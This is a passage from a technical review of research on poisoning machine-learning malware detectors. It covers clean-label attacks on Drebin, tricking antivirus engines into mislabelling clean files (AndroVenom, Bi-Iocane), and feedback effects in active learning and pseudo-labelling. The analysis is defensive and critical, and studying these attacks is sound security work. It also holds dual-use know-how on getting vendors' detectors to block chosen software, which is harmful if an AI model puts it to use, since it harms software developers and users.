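Suciu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could make a classifier accept one chosen malicious Android app as clean by adding correctly labelled files to its training data. They rebuilt Drebin, a linear SVM that uses features such as an app's permissions and the web addresses in its code, and trained and tested it on data from 123,453 apps. The attacker took harmless apps that already resembled the malicious one and gave them more of its features, but few enough that they would still look harmless to whoever labelled them.

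Suciu and colleagues simulated 1,717 of these attacks, each with a different target, and allowed at most 425 altered apps, or 0.5% of the training set. Half of the attacks succeeded when the attacker knew everything about the detector. The successful ones used 77 altered apps on average, about 0.1% of the training set, and the detector's F1 score stayed at about 99% of its earlier value. A vendor that looked only at overall performance would probably have missed the attack. A data filter from Nelson's group, which discards training files that lower accuracy, found none of the altered apps in the attacks on which it finished running.

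Suciu and colleagues built more than 19,000 altered apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, where 89% received the clean verdict the attack needed. This suggests that an attacker could get the necessary labels. However, they had changed only the file that declares each app's permissions and components. When the attacker could change only that file, the attack's success rate fell from 50% to 32%.

Limited knowledge was a bigger obstacle. An attacker who knew 60% of the detector's features succeeded in 12% of attempts. One who knew 20% succeeded in 3%, although tests on a home-made copy of the detector had suggested 79%. An attacker who knew all the features but only a tenth of the training apps succeeded in 27% of attempts. Commercial vendors keep many of their features secret, so the 50% figure is better read as an upper limit for this design.

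Suciu and colleagues mention an attacker who wants a detector to block a competitor's harmless app and would alter malware to resemble it. They treat this goal as equivalent in theory to getting malware accepted as clean, but they tested only the latter, which they thought attackers would want more. The attack on a harmless app could behave differently because clean apps outnumber malware by about 21 to 1 in the Drebin data. Seventy-seven altered files would make up about 2% of the malicious class, which might make them more influential but also easier to notice.

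Most of the failed attacks ran out of altered apps before the target's verdict changed. Suciu and colleagues suggest that some targets are too far from the boundary. If the same holds for clean software, an attacker would find it much harder to get a well-known calculator blocked than a packed installer that already scores near the threshold.

The design also limited the effect on how other files were classified. The experiment therefore shows that a few correctly labelled files can shift the boundary locally, but not whether a larger number could degrade the detector overall.

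### Clean programs altered to look malicious

Kozák and Jureček tried to harm the whole classifier. They adapted seven tools that researchers had built to disguise malware so that the tools could also alter a harmless Windows program until a detector classified it as malicious or the tool ran out of attempts. One tool worked against two detectors, so there were eight settings, six targeting MalConv and two targeting a model made of decision trees. The tools produced 15,229 altered clean files, all from programs in a fresh Windows 10 installation, and 39,813 altered malware files.

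Between 16% and 98% of the altered clean files fooled the classifier they targeted, depending on the setting. An earlier study from the same group had used altered clean files to raise the false-positive rate by 3.45% for a decision-tree model and 14.29% for MalConv. These are evasion results, so the verdicts on the original programs did not change.

For the poisoning experiments, Kozák and Jureček trained a new decision-tree model on altered files mixed with genuine ones from EMBER, the predecessor of EMBER2024. They tested it on EMBER's 200,000 test files, half of them malicious. In the larger experiment, the training set had 30,000 files, including altered files from all eight settings. The results for 10% contamination were as follows.

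| False-positive rate | Detection with altered clean files | Detection with altered malware | Detection with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83.88% | 86.07% | 86.43% |
| 2% | 89.42% | 90.58% | 90.92% |
| 3% | 91.80% | 92.79% | 92.77% |
| 4% | 92.96% | 93.92% | 93.81% |
| 5% | 93.41% | 94.81% | 94.67% |

Altered clean files did more damage than altered malware at every false-positive rate, by 1 to 2.2 percentage points. At 100% contamination, altered files made up all 15,000 files in one of the two classes, so 10% contamination appears to mean 1,500 altered files, or only 5% of the whole training set.

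The table measures lost detection at a fixed false-positive rate, so any rise in false positives has to be inferred by holding the detection rate constant instead. To catch about 93% of malware, a vendor would have to accept a false-positive rate of 3% with altered malware in the training set and nearly 4% with altered clean files. Over a million clean files, that is up to 10,000 extra false alarms, which arise only if the vendor keeps the same detection rate.

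Kozák and Jureček do not state which labels the altered files carried. Their design implies that the files kept their true labels, since altered files replaced genuine files of a single class while the two classes stayed equal in size. If so, the altered clean files made the model more lenient, which would tend to reduce false positives at an unchanged threshold. The experiment is therefore evidence that correctly labelled clean files can make the classes harder to distinguish, but weak evidence for an attack meant to get clean software flagged.

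It is also unclear how much of the damage came from the alterations. The table compares kinds of contamination but has no column for an unpoisoned model. The altered clean files all came from one Windows installation and replaced more varied software, which could lower detection even without the alterations. Adding the same Windows programs unaltered would have separated the two effects. The mixed set's results are also hard to explain. At 1% and 2%, it did slightly less damage than altered malware alone, although it included some of the apparently more harmful clean files.

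Another experiment used one setting at a time and no more than 2,000 training files. The unpoisoned model detected only 62.44% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate, far below what a usable product needs. With 10% contamination, detection ranged from 59.58% to 63.84%, so some poisoned models did better than the unpoisoned one. Altered malware was more harmful in five settings and altered clean files in three, but detection averaged 61.6% for both across all eight. Kozák and Jureček see no significant difference and attribute this to the small training set.

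They also do not report how close the altered files were to the boundary of the model they poisoned. A tool that stops altering a file as soon as the target model's classification changes should leave the file near that model's boundary. But most of the tools targeted MalConv, while the poisoned model used decision trees and different features, so a file near MalConv's boundary could be far from the poisoned model's.

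### Altered malware with right and wrong labels

*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, May 2026) describes an experiment that deliberately varied the training labels. Košťál and Jureček took samples from a large collection of Windows malware altered by five tools, labelled a chosen fraction of them clean and the rest malicious, and trained decision-tree models on these samples plus ordinary files. The fraction represents how often the altered malware would also fool a second classifier that supplied the labels, much as in a system that trains on pseudo-labels.

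They tried 11 fractions, from none to all, and nine amounts of altered malware, from 0.1% to 20% of the training data. That made 99 models for each of two datasets, one organised by malware family and the other by type, such as trojan or spyware. For each model, they measured the F1 score on ordinary files and the share of held-out altered malware that it classified as clean.

On the family dataset, the model missed 26.1% of altered malware without poisoning and 92.8% when altered files mislabelled as clean made up 0.5% of its training data. Its F1 score on ordinary files was 0.9960 in both cases, so a standard test would have shown no change. On the type dataset, the model missed 72.9% of altered malware even without poisoning, and high rates of mislabelling increased that share.

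When few labels were wrong, the effect reversed, and the attacker's files made the detector better at catching altered malware. On the family dataset, the poisoned models generally caught more altered malware than the unpoisoned one if at most one label in ten was wrong, and less if two or more in ten were wrong. On the type dataset, they could tolerate errors in about two labels in ten.

These figures probably overstate what an attacker could achieve against a commercial product. The altered files in the training and test sets came from the same tools, so the model could learn marks left by the tools. Those marks should be rare in ordinary software, which would help explain why 0.5% was enough. The family dataset covers only 17 families, and the unpoisoned model trained on it detected just 27.5% of malware in the type dataset. Košťál and Jureček had no dates for the files, so they shuffled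 them instead of keeping them in time order. Some faulty duplicates also remained in the data for the poisoning tests.

The files were also more thoroughly disguised than near-boundary files would be. When several tools had altered the same piece of malware, Košťál and Jureček usually kept the version that the original EMBER classifier scored as least malicious, unless it was much larger than the unaltered file. But the disguise depended on the classifier, and the tools had little success against the EMBER2024 model. About 3,000 files in the family dataset that EMBER had classified as clean before alteration were classified as malicious afterwards.

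The mislabelled files make the classifier less likely to flag files, so they would not help an attacker who wants false positives. Clean files labelled malicious could help, and other researchers have obtained those by tricking antivirus engines.

Some experiments change only the training labels and leave the files unaltered. In *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023) trained eight kinds of classifier on data from 216,352 Windows files, randomly flipping 10% and then 20% of the labels in both classes. The accuracy of logistic regression, one of the better classifiers, fell from 92.3% to 83.3% and then 77.6%. Other results were erratic. A small neural network improved from 71.9% to 83.3% when 10% of the labels were flipped. A decision tree scored only 59.7% before any labels were flipped, less than it would have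 scored by calling every file malicious.

The published figures also suggest that some of the flipped labels reached the test set, although Aryal and colleagues say they did not change it. Each class's share of the test files can be calculated from a model's accuracy, precision (the share of its positive verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of the positive class that it finds). For several models, the smaller class appears to grow from about 35% of the test files to 38% and then 41%, which is what flipping 10% and 20% of all labels would produce. If this is right, even a perfect detector would have scored only 90% and 80% accuracy at those two levels, and much of the apparent damage came from counting correct answers as errors. In any case, random label errors are much less harmful than chosen ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about near-boundary files.

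### What it costs to learn from disguised malware

Defenders sometimes use adversarial training, which adds disguised malware with correct malicious labels to the training set so that the model learns to catch it. An attacker who submits disguised malware that analysts label correctly has much the same effect on the model. The side effects of adversarial training are therefore a rough guide to how well the attack could work.

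Košťál and Jureček used several tools that disguise malware by inserting material from harmless programs. A model that learns to catch the disguised malware may therefore also score those harmless programs as more malicious.

*Rethinking the Security of Machine Learning in Malware Detection* (Bostani, 2025) describes a version of Drebin that counted permission to use the internet as evidence that an app was clean, because the permission was more common in clean apps than in malware in the study's Android data. Adding the permission to malware that lacked it reduced the detection rate from 96.4% to 86.3%. A model that trains on such malware has to stop counting the permission as evidence that an app is clean. Harmless apps whose scores depended on that evidence would then move closer to the detection threshold, and some might be flagged as malware.

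The available measurements suggest that the average loss in performance can be small. With every label correct, the F1 score on Košťál and Jureček's family dataset stayed between 0.9959 and 0.9966, even when altered malware made up 20% of the training data, compared with 0.9960 for the unpoisoned model. In Kozák and Jureček's small experiment, altered malware, presumably with correct labels, lowered detection at a 1% false-positive rate by an average of 0.9 percentage points. Some of that drop may have occurred because the altered files replaced genuine malware in the training set.

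But F1 is a poor measure of false positives when a detector starts out with very few. The unpoisoned model in the family dataset had a precision of 0.9999, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 0.01% in a test set with equal numbers of clean and malicious files. An F1 score of 0.9959 is compatible with a rate of up to 0.8%, if the model also caught more malware. The true rate was probably much lower, but in principle false alarms could increase eighty-fold while F1 barely changed.

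An average over all clean files could also miss harm to a particular group of them. Košťál and Jureček took their harmless material from the Chromium browser and a collection of portable applications. Checking whether the retrained models flagged those programs would be the most telling test, but their F1 scores and evasion rates don't measure this.

Bostani also measured the drawbacks of hardening a detector by changing its features or their weights instead of adding disguised malware to the training set. He trained four versions of Drebin on 50,000 Android apps and tested them on 25,000 clean apps and 5,000 malicious ones. The last column gives the share of disguised malware that each version caught when the attacker had used a method called EvadeDroid to prepare it against the original version.

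| Version | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Disguised malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.2% | 1.4% | 26.8% |
| Weights spread over more features | 77.0% | 1.0% | 72.1% |
| Only the 500 most influential features | 79.5% | 1.3% | 49.8% |
| Related features grouped together | 77.5% | 1.3% | 94.6% |

Hardening did not raise false positives in this test, but it lowered the detection rate by 8 to 10 percentage points. The last version, Bostani's own, relied more on groups of related features than on single ones, so its verdicts did not change when he added the internet permission. It still caught only 13.8% of disguised malware from an attacker who fully knew the model and used a stronger method.

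The false-positive rates make the hardened versions look better than they are, though, because the four detectors struck different balances between catching malware and flagging clean apps. A vendor that lowered the threshold to recover the lost detections would flag more clean apps, and the table does not show how many. Comparing detection rates at a single false-positive rate, as Kozák and Jureček did, would show how much of the loss came from worse separation of malicious and clean apps and how much from a stricter threshold.

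Bostani argues that the results of adversarial training depend on the data, the features, the model's flexibility and how realistic the disguised files are, and that researchers should study these together. On this view, a loss of accuracy on ordinary files results partly from how the defender trains the model. A flexible model with informative features may be able to separate disguised malware from the clean programs it imitates, while a simple one has to raise the scores of both. A vendor can also choose which disguised files to add and how many, and can include the imitated programs with clean labels. When an attacker supplies the files, the vendor can make those corrections only after recognising which clean programs the malware imitates.

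## Experiments that trick antivirus engines into mislabelling clean files

Antivirus products supply the labels for many training sets, so an attacker can try to get harmless files labelled malicious by making those products raise false alarms. Two research teams have succeeded at this, one with Android apps and the other with Windows programs. In both cases, classifiers trained on the false labels flagged clean programs that the researchers had chosen in advance. There is less evidence that the attack reduces classifiers' accuracy on software in general, and neither team tested repeated retraining.

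### How verdicts become labels

VirusTotal returns a verdict from each antivirus engine (the part of a product that scans files) and leaves its users to combine them. Most researchers simply count. If c engines flag a file and the researcher has chosen a cut-off of k, then

label = malicious if c ≥ k, and clean otherwise

Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, surveyed 115 papers from 2008 to 2018 that used VirusTotal. Of the 93 that explained their labelling, 82 called a file malicious if a set number of engines flagged it, and 50 set that number at one. All but 11 of the 115 papers relied on a single scan.

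A single scan can be badly out of date. *Maat* (Salem, Banescu and Pretschner, 2020) re-examined an Android adware app that a published dataset listed as clean. No engine flagged it in 2013, but 17 did in 2018 and about ten in 2019. A researcher using a threshold of one or four engines would now label it malicious, but one requiring half of all engines to agree would still label it clean.

Zhu and colleagues re-scanned 14,423 newly submitted Windows files every day for over a year to measure how often verdicts change. All 65 engines kept their initial verdicts on only about 9% of the files. More than half of the changes reversed the next day. Engine updates were the main cause of the changes, but Zhu and colleagues could not explain about 15% of them, in which the same version of an engine gave different verdicts on consecutive scans.

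VirusTotal also adds and removes engines. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) compares two scans of ten apps, taken six weeks apart. The number of engines flagging the app stayed the same for only three apps, and for one of those only because two engines had swapped verdicts.

Counting how many engines flag a file smooths out most of this noise. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, labels were fairly stable with any cut-off from 2 to 39 engines, though not with the popular cut-off of one. But a stable label can still be wrong. When the team used commercial code-protection tools to disguise two harmless programs, several engines raised many false alarms, including four of the nine that other researchers had considered reputable. It was then hard to find a cut-off that made over 90% of the malicious labels correct without missing half of the malware.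 Several engines can therefore already be flagging a clean program if it is protected with such tools.

The engines' votes are not independent either. Zhu and colleagues found groups of engines that nearly always agreed, and some engines have copied others in real incidents. One group contained five engines, enough to meet a five-vote cut-off by themselves. EMBER2024 reduces this risk by requiring votes from five products without known business ties.

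A vendor's engine on VirusTotal may also differ from the one on its customers' machines. Zhu and colleagues compared 36 products and found that 26 had higher precision in their desktop versions than on VirusTotal. A training set labelled through VirusTotal can therefore include false alarms that the vendor's customers would not have seen.

### Why a small change can flip the label but not the features

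Antivirus engines still rely heavily on patterns, such as the fingerprint of a known malicious file or a particular sequence of bytes, so their verdicts can depend on details that have little to do with what a program does. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations in Online Malware Detection*, made about 179,000 altered versions of 23,184 Android apps and collected 971,000 VirusTotal reports on them. Re-signing an app with a different key doesn't change its code, but it lowered their measure of how malicious the engines rated the apps by about a quarter. They attribute much of the drop to engines that look for blacklisted apps or check signing certificates.

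A machine-learning classifier usually works from features that summarise much more of the file than an antivirus signature does. If an attacker adds a 500-byte pattern to a one-megabyte program, the pattern may match a malware signature exactly while making up only 0.05% of the bytes. The antivirus engine then labels the program malicious, even though the program's features have hardly changed. A classifier that uses the engine's labels is then trained on an almost unaltered clean program labelled as malicious.

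Such a file is close to the engine's boundary but need not be close to the classifier's. If the classifier confidently scores it as clean, training on the wrong malicious label under logistic loss produces nearly the largest possible gradient with respect to that score. The file is then not the kind of near-boundary file the original attack uses, although it may be more effective.

The effect is strongest on the program that the attacker copied, because the copy shares nearly all its features. Suppose that n copies labelled malicious and m copies labelled clean have identical features. Their total logistic loss is

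n·log(1 + e^(−f)) + m·log(1 + e^f)

where f is the score that they all receive. The loss is lowest when e^f = n/m, which corresponds to a predicted probability of malice of n/(n + m). Five malicious-labelled copies against one clean-labelled original give 83%, and a hundred give 99%. If the vendor flags files only above 99%, five copies should not be enough. If the training set contains no clean-labelled copy, however, the only resistance comes from other clean programs with similar features and from limits on how closely the model fits its data.

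### AndroVenom

Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Under Siege*, built AndroVenom, an attack on Android classifiers. They inserted a small file that engines already recognised as malicious into a harmless app, where it had no effect when the app ran. Common feature extractors ignored that part of the app, so the classifier's input did not change.

The researchers tested the labels by uploading 160 altered apps to VirusTotal. Every app was flagged, on average by 13 of 62 engines. The paper's introduction gives an average of 20, but the measured average is 13. Two separate case studies reached 22 detections. Even 13 exceeds the cut-off in most labelling schemes. As a control, the researchers rebuilt 20,284 apps without inserting anything, and no engine flagged any of them.

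Another test ran nine mobile antivirus products offline. At least one product flagged each of the 19,067 altered apps that installed successfully. Lan and colleagues report an average detection rate of 2%, which cannot be right because detection by one product in nine is already 11%. They may have meant an average of two products.

For the poisoning experiments, the team simulated the labels instead of uploading more files, to avoid contaminating public data. They used about 41,000 apps, half of them malicious, and randomly split them ten times into 80% for training and 20% for testing.

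In the untargeted attack, they chose clean training apps at random and labelled them malicious. They then measured each classifier's false-positive rate on unaltered apps at a fixed detection rate, which was 95% for the first three rows and 90% for the last two. Three classifiers used Drebin's features, one used MaMaDroid's (sequences of calls to system functions), and one used MalScan's (the network of calls between functions).

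| Classifier | No poisoning | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear SVM | 1.7% | 2.2% | 3.6% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Drebin, decision trees | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| Drebin, neural network | 2.1% | 2.8% | 6.9% | 11.1% | 13.9% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| MalScan, random forest | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 2.6% |

This is direct evidence that labelling clean files as malicious can raise false positives across ordinary software. Because the detection rate is held fixed, a vendor that reset the threshold to undo the increase would miss more malware.

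The effect is modest at low poisoning ratios, especially for the decision trees, which are the closest to the EMBER2024 model. With 1% poisoning, their false-positive rate rose from 0.6% to 0.7%, or 1,000 extra false alarms per million clean files. With 20% poisoning, there was a fivefold rise, but this required relabelling about 40% of the clean training apps.

Lan and colleagues emphasise the losses at a stricter setting, a 0.1% false-positive rate. At that setting, 1% poisoning lowered the neural network's detection rate from 54.9% to 43.3%, though the network was a poor detector there even before the attack. The decision trees' detection rate fell only from 85.2% to 83.9%, much less than their results varied between random splits.

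The simulation may exaggerate the damage because Lan and colleagues appear to have changed the labels of clean apps already in the training set. A real attacker would add altered copies, and the vendor might still have the correctly labelled originals in its training set to counteract them. However, the team chose the apps at random, and an attacker who chose the most influential ones might do more damage.

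### Making a classifier block one app

Lan and colleagues also tried to make the classifiers flag TikTok as malicious without changing their verdicts on other apps. This resembles the attack on a competitor's app that Suciu and colleagues had described but not tested. Lan and colleagues generated slight variants of TikTok's features, all labelled malicious, and added them to the training set. Five variants made up 0.015% of the training set. The table shows the share of runs in which the classifier then flagged the real TikTok app.

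| Classifier | 5 variants, 1% false-positive rate | 5 variants, 0.1% | 100 variants, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear SVM | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Drebin, decision trees | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Drebin, neural network | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| MalScan, random forest | 100% | 80% | 100% |

The well-known figure of 0.015% therefore applies to a single app and depends heavily on the decision threshold. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the linear SVM did not flag TikTok even with 1,000 variants, and the decision trees needed 500 to flag it in every run. A vendor with a strict threshold is harder to attack, as expected from the calculation with n and m, although two of the classifiers remained very vulnerable.

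These variants existed only as sets of feature values, so the team did not have to build working apps or get them through a vendor's collection process. A vendor could also exempt a famous app by recognising its developer's digital signature, as Lan and colleagues suggest. An attacker cannot keep that signature after altering the file. A small developer whose software is not on any vendor's list would have less protection.

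The experiments also tested a filter that removes training files whose labels differ from those of their nearest neighbours. The filter can easily miss copies of one app, because they are each other's neighbours and all have the same false label. With 100 variants and a 1% false-positive rate, every classifier still flagged TikTok in at least 90% of runs. At 0.1%, the filter stopped some of the attacks, but even without an attack it lowered the MalScan classifier's detection rate from 66.8% to 18.5% or less.

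### Bi-Iocane

AndroVenom relied on a part of the app that the classifier ignores. *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, a September 2026 preprint by Yang, Wang and colleagues, introduces Bi-Iocane, an attack that needs neither such a part nor any knowledge of the classifier. It can make antivirus engines label malware as clean by disrupting the patterns they recognise, or label clean Windows programs as malicious by adding such patterns. The changes are small enough that they should barely alter the features most classifiers use.

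The team tested 13 antivirus engines and found patterns that made ten of them flag clean programs. The average success rate across those ten was 85.96%. Four engines were wrong almost every time, while the two most resistant were wrong on about 54% of files. The method found no usable pattern for the other three engines. If those three count as zero, the average across all 13 is 66%.

Yang, Wang and colleagues then submitted 30 clean programs to VirusTotal before and after altering them. The average number of detections per program rose from 0 to 25.90. The team had patterns for only ten engines, so many others presumably recognise the same patterns or share technology with those ten. The new average is far above the cut-off of about ten that the team calls common. It is also well inside the range where Zhu and colleagues found labels to be stable, although nobody has measured how long these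 particular labels last.

Hiding malware was harder. The same test on 30 malicious programs lowered their average number of detections from 52.40 to 29.43, which would still be enough for a malicious label under most rules. Counting verdicts from many engines therefore protects better against false clean labels than against false malicious ones, because an attacker who wants a malicious label needs to fool only some of the engines.

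To test the effect on training, the team collected 241,070 Windows files, about half of which were malicious, and used 70% of them all for training. They chose eight detectors that work from six kinds of features, including raw bytes, program structure and images made from the file. The targets were the 30 clean and 30 malicious programs from the VirusTotal test. Before poisoning, every detector classified all 60 correctly.

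For each target, the team made altered versions with flipped labels and added them to the training set. They trained each detector from scratch and checked its verdict on the original program. The table shows the average share of the 30 clean targets that the detectors flagged, first with labels from Microsoft Defender alone and then with labels from all 13 engines.

| Altered files per target | Share of training set, all 60 targets | Clean targets flagged, Defender labels | Clean targets flagged, 13-engine labels |
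|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22% | 74.6% | 58.3% |
| 10 | 0.40% | 80.8% | 71.3% |
| 25 | 0.96% | 88.8% | 80.4% |
| 50 | 1.87% | 95.8% | 81.3% |
| 100 | 3.71% | 97.5% | 87.5% |

The poisoning ratio of 0.06% that the preprint emphasises is for one target with 100 altered files. The altered files for all 60 targets made up 3.7% of the training set, or about 6,000 files. When the team targeted only one clean program, a component of Kaspersky's antivirus software, 100 altered files were enough to make all eight detectors flag it.

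A file counted as malicious if any of the 13 engines flagged it, so the attacker could have used a pattern for just one engine, as in the Defender test. Yang, Wang and colleagues instead put patterns for all the vulnerable engines into each clean program. They think these larger changes made the altered files less like the originals, which would explain the lower success rate.

Decision trees offer little protection here, because attacker files that are nearly identical to a single clean program can easily outnumber the clean software in that program's leaf. With labels from Defender and five altered files per target, the detector modelled on EMBER misclassified all 60 targets.

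The choice of targets probably also helped the attack. The team took them from its test files, so the training set apparently contained no clean-labelled originals to counteract the altered copies. A vendor's training set is likely to include popular programs already, often in several versions, but it may not include obscure ones. In that respect, the experiment resembles an attack on a small firm's software more than one on a Windows component.

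### How close this comes to gradual erosion

Gradual erosion would raise false positives across ordinary software as a vendor keeps retraining. AndroVenom's untargeted test measured that kind of broad harm, but only after one round of training. Bi-Iocane's main test did not measure it. Yang, Wang and colleagues describe the boundary as shifting gradually, but they mean that it moves further as they add more altered copies to a single training set. They did not let a poisoned model influence the next collection of files or let the attacker adapt to that model.

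The detectors' performance on other files changed little. The average F1 score across all eight started at 97.43% and fell by at most 0.15 percentage points, and by only 0.06 points in the test with 60 targets and 13-engine labels. Both drops are also averaged over the five poisoning ratios, so the drop at the highest ratio could be larger. These averages would barely reflect harm to a few chosen programs, but they suggest there was no large general loss of accuracy.

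These results do not rule out a loss that would matter to a vendor. The preprint gives no false-positive rates for the poisoned detectors. If the detectors missed the same number of malicious files as before, a drop of 0.06 points in F1 would mean the false-positive rate rose by about 0.12 percentage points, or 1,200 extra false alarms per million clean files. Many uses require a total rate below 0.1%. The drop could equally come from missed malware, since half of the poisoned files were meant to make malware look clean, or from ordinary variation between training runs.

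Yang, Wang and colleagues tested only the original targets individually, so their results don't show whether the harm spreads to similar programs. A detector that learns to flag one packed installer might also flag the next version, or other programs made with the same installer software. If similar programs were affected, an attacker could do wide damage with a few well-chosen targets.

Even without such spreading, harm could accumulate. If a vendor keeps old training files, an attacker could add new targets before each update while the earlier ones stayed blocked. The number of blocked programs would grow steadily, even if no poisoned model made the next one easier to attack. Neither team tested this approach, and it would fail if the vendor found and removed the earlier files.

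The number of files needed depends on how well a few altered files per program work in larger training sets. At 100 altered files per program, blocking 1,000 programs would take 100,000 files, or about 3.8% of a training set the size of EMBER2024's. At five per program, blocking them would take 5,000 files, or 0.2%. Zhu and colleagues cite a report that VirusTotal receives over a million submissions a day, so neither number would stand out by volume alone. But five altered files might have less effect among 2.6 million files than they did in a training set about a fifteenth as large.

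Both teams also assumed that the vendor would collect the altered files and keep their labels. Yang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real pipelines may check where files came from, remove duplicates, re-scan them later or have people review them. Removing duplicates could seriously hinder the attack, because targeting each program depends on many nearly identical copies, and a weekly filter like EMBER2024's might keep only one. The attacker would then have to make the copies more varied, and so less like the target, or spread them over many weeks.

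## Experiments on detectors that are updated again and again

AndroVenom and Bi-Iocane each poisoned a single round of training. Gradual erosion would need many rounds, with each poisoned model making the next one easier to degrade. No experiment found so far tracks the false-positive rate on ordinary software through many poisoned updates. The closest experiments track missed malware or overall accuracy, and some poison the data only once. They do show how borderline files get into an update and how much weight they have in it. Both depend on who chooses the new files and who labels them.

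### How borderline files get into an update

The simplest policy is to retrain at fixed intervals on everything collected so far. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* compares this with retraining only when a separate model detects drift, which requires fewer updates. If the vendor trains on all its files, a borderline file has extra influence only because training adjusts the model more for files it classifies with low confidence.

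Every new file used for retraining needs a label. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) points out that there are too many files to take each one apart by hand or run it in an isolated test environment. Many vendors would therefore have experts label only some of the new files. *Trident* (2026) describes this approach, active learning, as the predominant technique against concept drift.

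A common rule selects the files on which the model is least confident. If p is the predicted probability that a file is malicious, then

confidence = max(p, 1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.5, so borderline files come first. Suppose that a vendor collects 100,000 files in a month and can label 400. An attacker supplied 500 of them, all close to p = 0.5, and another 600 genuine files are equally uncertain. The hostile files are 0.5% of the collection, but they will take about 45% of the labels, because 500/(500 + 600) ≈ 0.45.

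The hostile files also use up analysts' time. Without them, the analysts in this example would have labelled 400 of the 600 uncertain genuine files, but now they label about 218. Some of the unlabelled files will be new installers or in-house tools whose scores would have come down if analysts had labelled them clean. False positives could therefore rise even if training on the hostile files did not change the model.

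The rule selects files that score near p = 0.5 for labeling, even if the vendor's decision threshold is much stricter. With a threshold of 0.99, a file that scores 0.99 is on the threshold but is not selected, because its score is far from 0.5. An attacker who wants analysts to see a file needs one that scores well below such a threshold.

Pseudo-labels require no analyst time, but nobody checks them. If the model gives a harmless file a malware probability of 0.52 and that prediction becomes the file's label, the next model trains on the file as malware. An attacker can cause this error without any malware or influence over antivirus products.

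Some near-boundary files probably reach vendors without anyone intending to poison a model. *Trident* cites earlier research showing that malware authors often submit early versions to public scanners such as VirusTotal, then revise them until no product detects them. The discarded versions presumably get closer to the boundary with each revision, and any vendor that collects files from the scanner receives them.

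### Monthly updates for Android malware

In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) developed a method that several later studies use as a baseline. They first measured how a classifier's performance changes without updates. The F1 score of a classifier trained on one year of Android apps fell from 0.99 to 0.76 after six months.

The detector has two parts. An encoder converts each app into a short list of numbers and is trained to place apps from the same malware family close together and unrelated apps further apart. A second network uses those numbers to classify the app. Each month, the system scores the uncertainty of each new app by treating its own classification as the true label and measuring how poorly the app fits it. Analysts label the most uncertain apps, and the model continues training from its existing weights. *The Impact of Train-Test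 Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024) describes the same cycle, in which each updated model is tested on the following month's apps.

Compared with the best earlier active-learning method, this reduced the share of malware the classifier missed from 14% to 9% and made its performance more stable.

Newer results make the method's advantage less clear. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tested twelve existing detectors on 224,965 apps uploaded to Google Play from 2021 to 2024. Most could get labels for 400 apps a month, chosen because the detector had low confidence in classifying them. Chen and colleagues' method had an F1 score of 38.1 out of 100, no better than two methods that combine decision trees, random forest (38.3) and LightGBM (38.1). DRMD, which uses reinforcement learning, had the highest score, 43.6.

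These scores are much lower than those in older studies. One reason may be that Herzog and colleagues counted an app as malware if as few as two antivirus products flagged it, so their malware set probably includes many disputed apps. They also gave the existing detectors the same list of 10,000 features, so the comparison does not test each method with its original inputs.

Chance can affect a detector's results as much as the choice of method. *R+R* (2024) took the continual active-learning detector that it treats as the state of the art and trained it five times, changing only the random starting values. The best and worst runs differed by 10.6% in average F1. In a single run, a gradual attack that lowered F1 by a few points would be hard to distinguish from that variation.

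### When the model supplies its own labels

DroidEvolver, an Android detector from 2019, updated itself with pseudo-labels (labels taken from its own predictions) to avoid paying for human ones. In 2021, Kan and colleagues removed sources of bias from the original evaluation and found that the detector's performance soon deteriorated. Wrong pseudo-labels went into training, and the updated model then produced more of them. This happened without an attacker, which is evidence that the feedback can start by accident. They still considered pseudo-labels promising, provided that a system learns only from reliable ones.

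A very simple classifier illustrates how an attacker could exploit repeated updates. It places every file on a line and gives each new file the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. A known clean program is at 0 and known malware is at 10, so the boundary is at 5. The attacker submits a harmless file just above 5, and the model labels it malicious, which moves the boundary to about 2.5. A second harmless file just above 2.5 moves it to about 1.25, and a third just above 1.25 moves it to about 0.6. The attack works only because each wrong label moves the boundary far enough for the next file to be mislabelled. If the attacker had submitted the third file at the start, the model would have labelled it clean and it would have done no harm.

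One human label can limit how far the attacker moves the boundary. If an analyst has already labelled a program at 4 as clean, the boundary starts at 7, and the attacker can push it towards 4 but never past it. Real classifiers also combine evidence from many files, so three files could not do this much damage. The example suggests that unusual software with no trusted clean example nearby is most at risk.

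Many systems accept only confident pseudo-labels, which excludes files at the boundary. The attacker would then need files that the classifier labels with just enough confidence to qualify, and each round might bring slightly more ordinary files up to that level. The attack should be slower, but the confidence requirement does not remove the feedback.

In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Carlini (2021) studied models outside malware detection that learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. He manipulated the resulting model with crafted examples that made up 0.1% of the dataset. He argues that unlabelled data is easy to poison because people check it less carefully than labelled data. The crafted examples were not programs that have to keep working, so the attack's success rate is weak evidence of how well it would work on malware classifiers,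 but it shows that an attacker can poison a model without controlling any labels.

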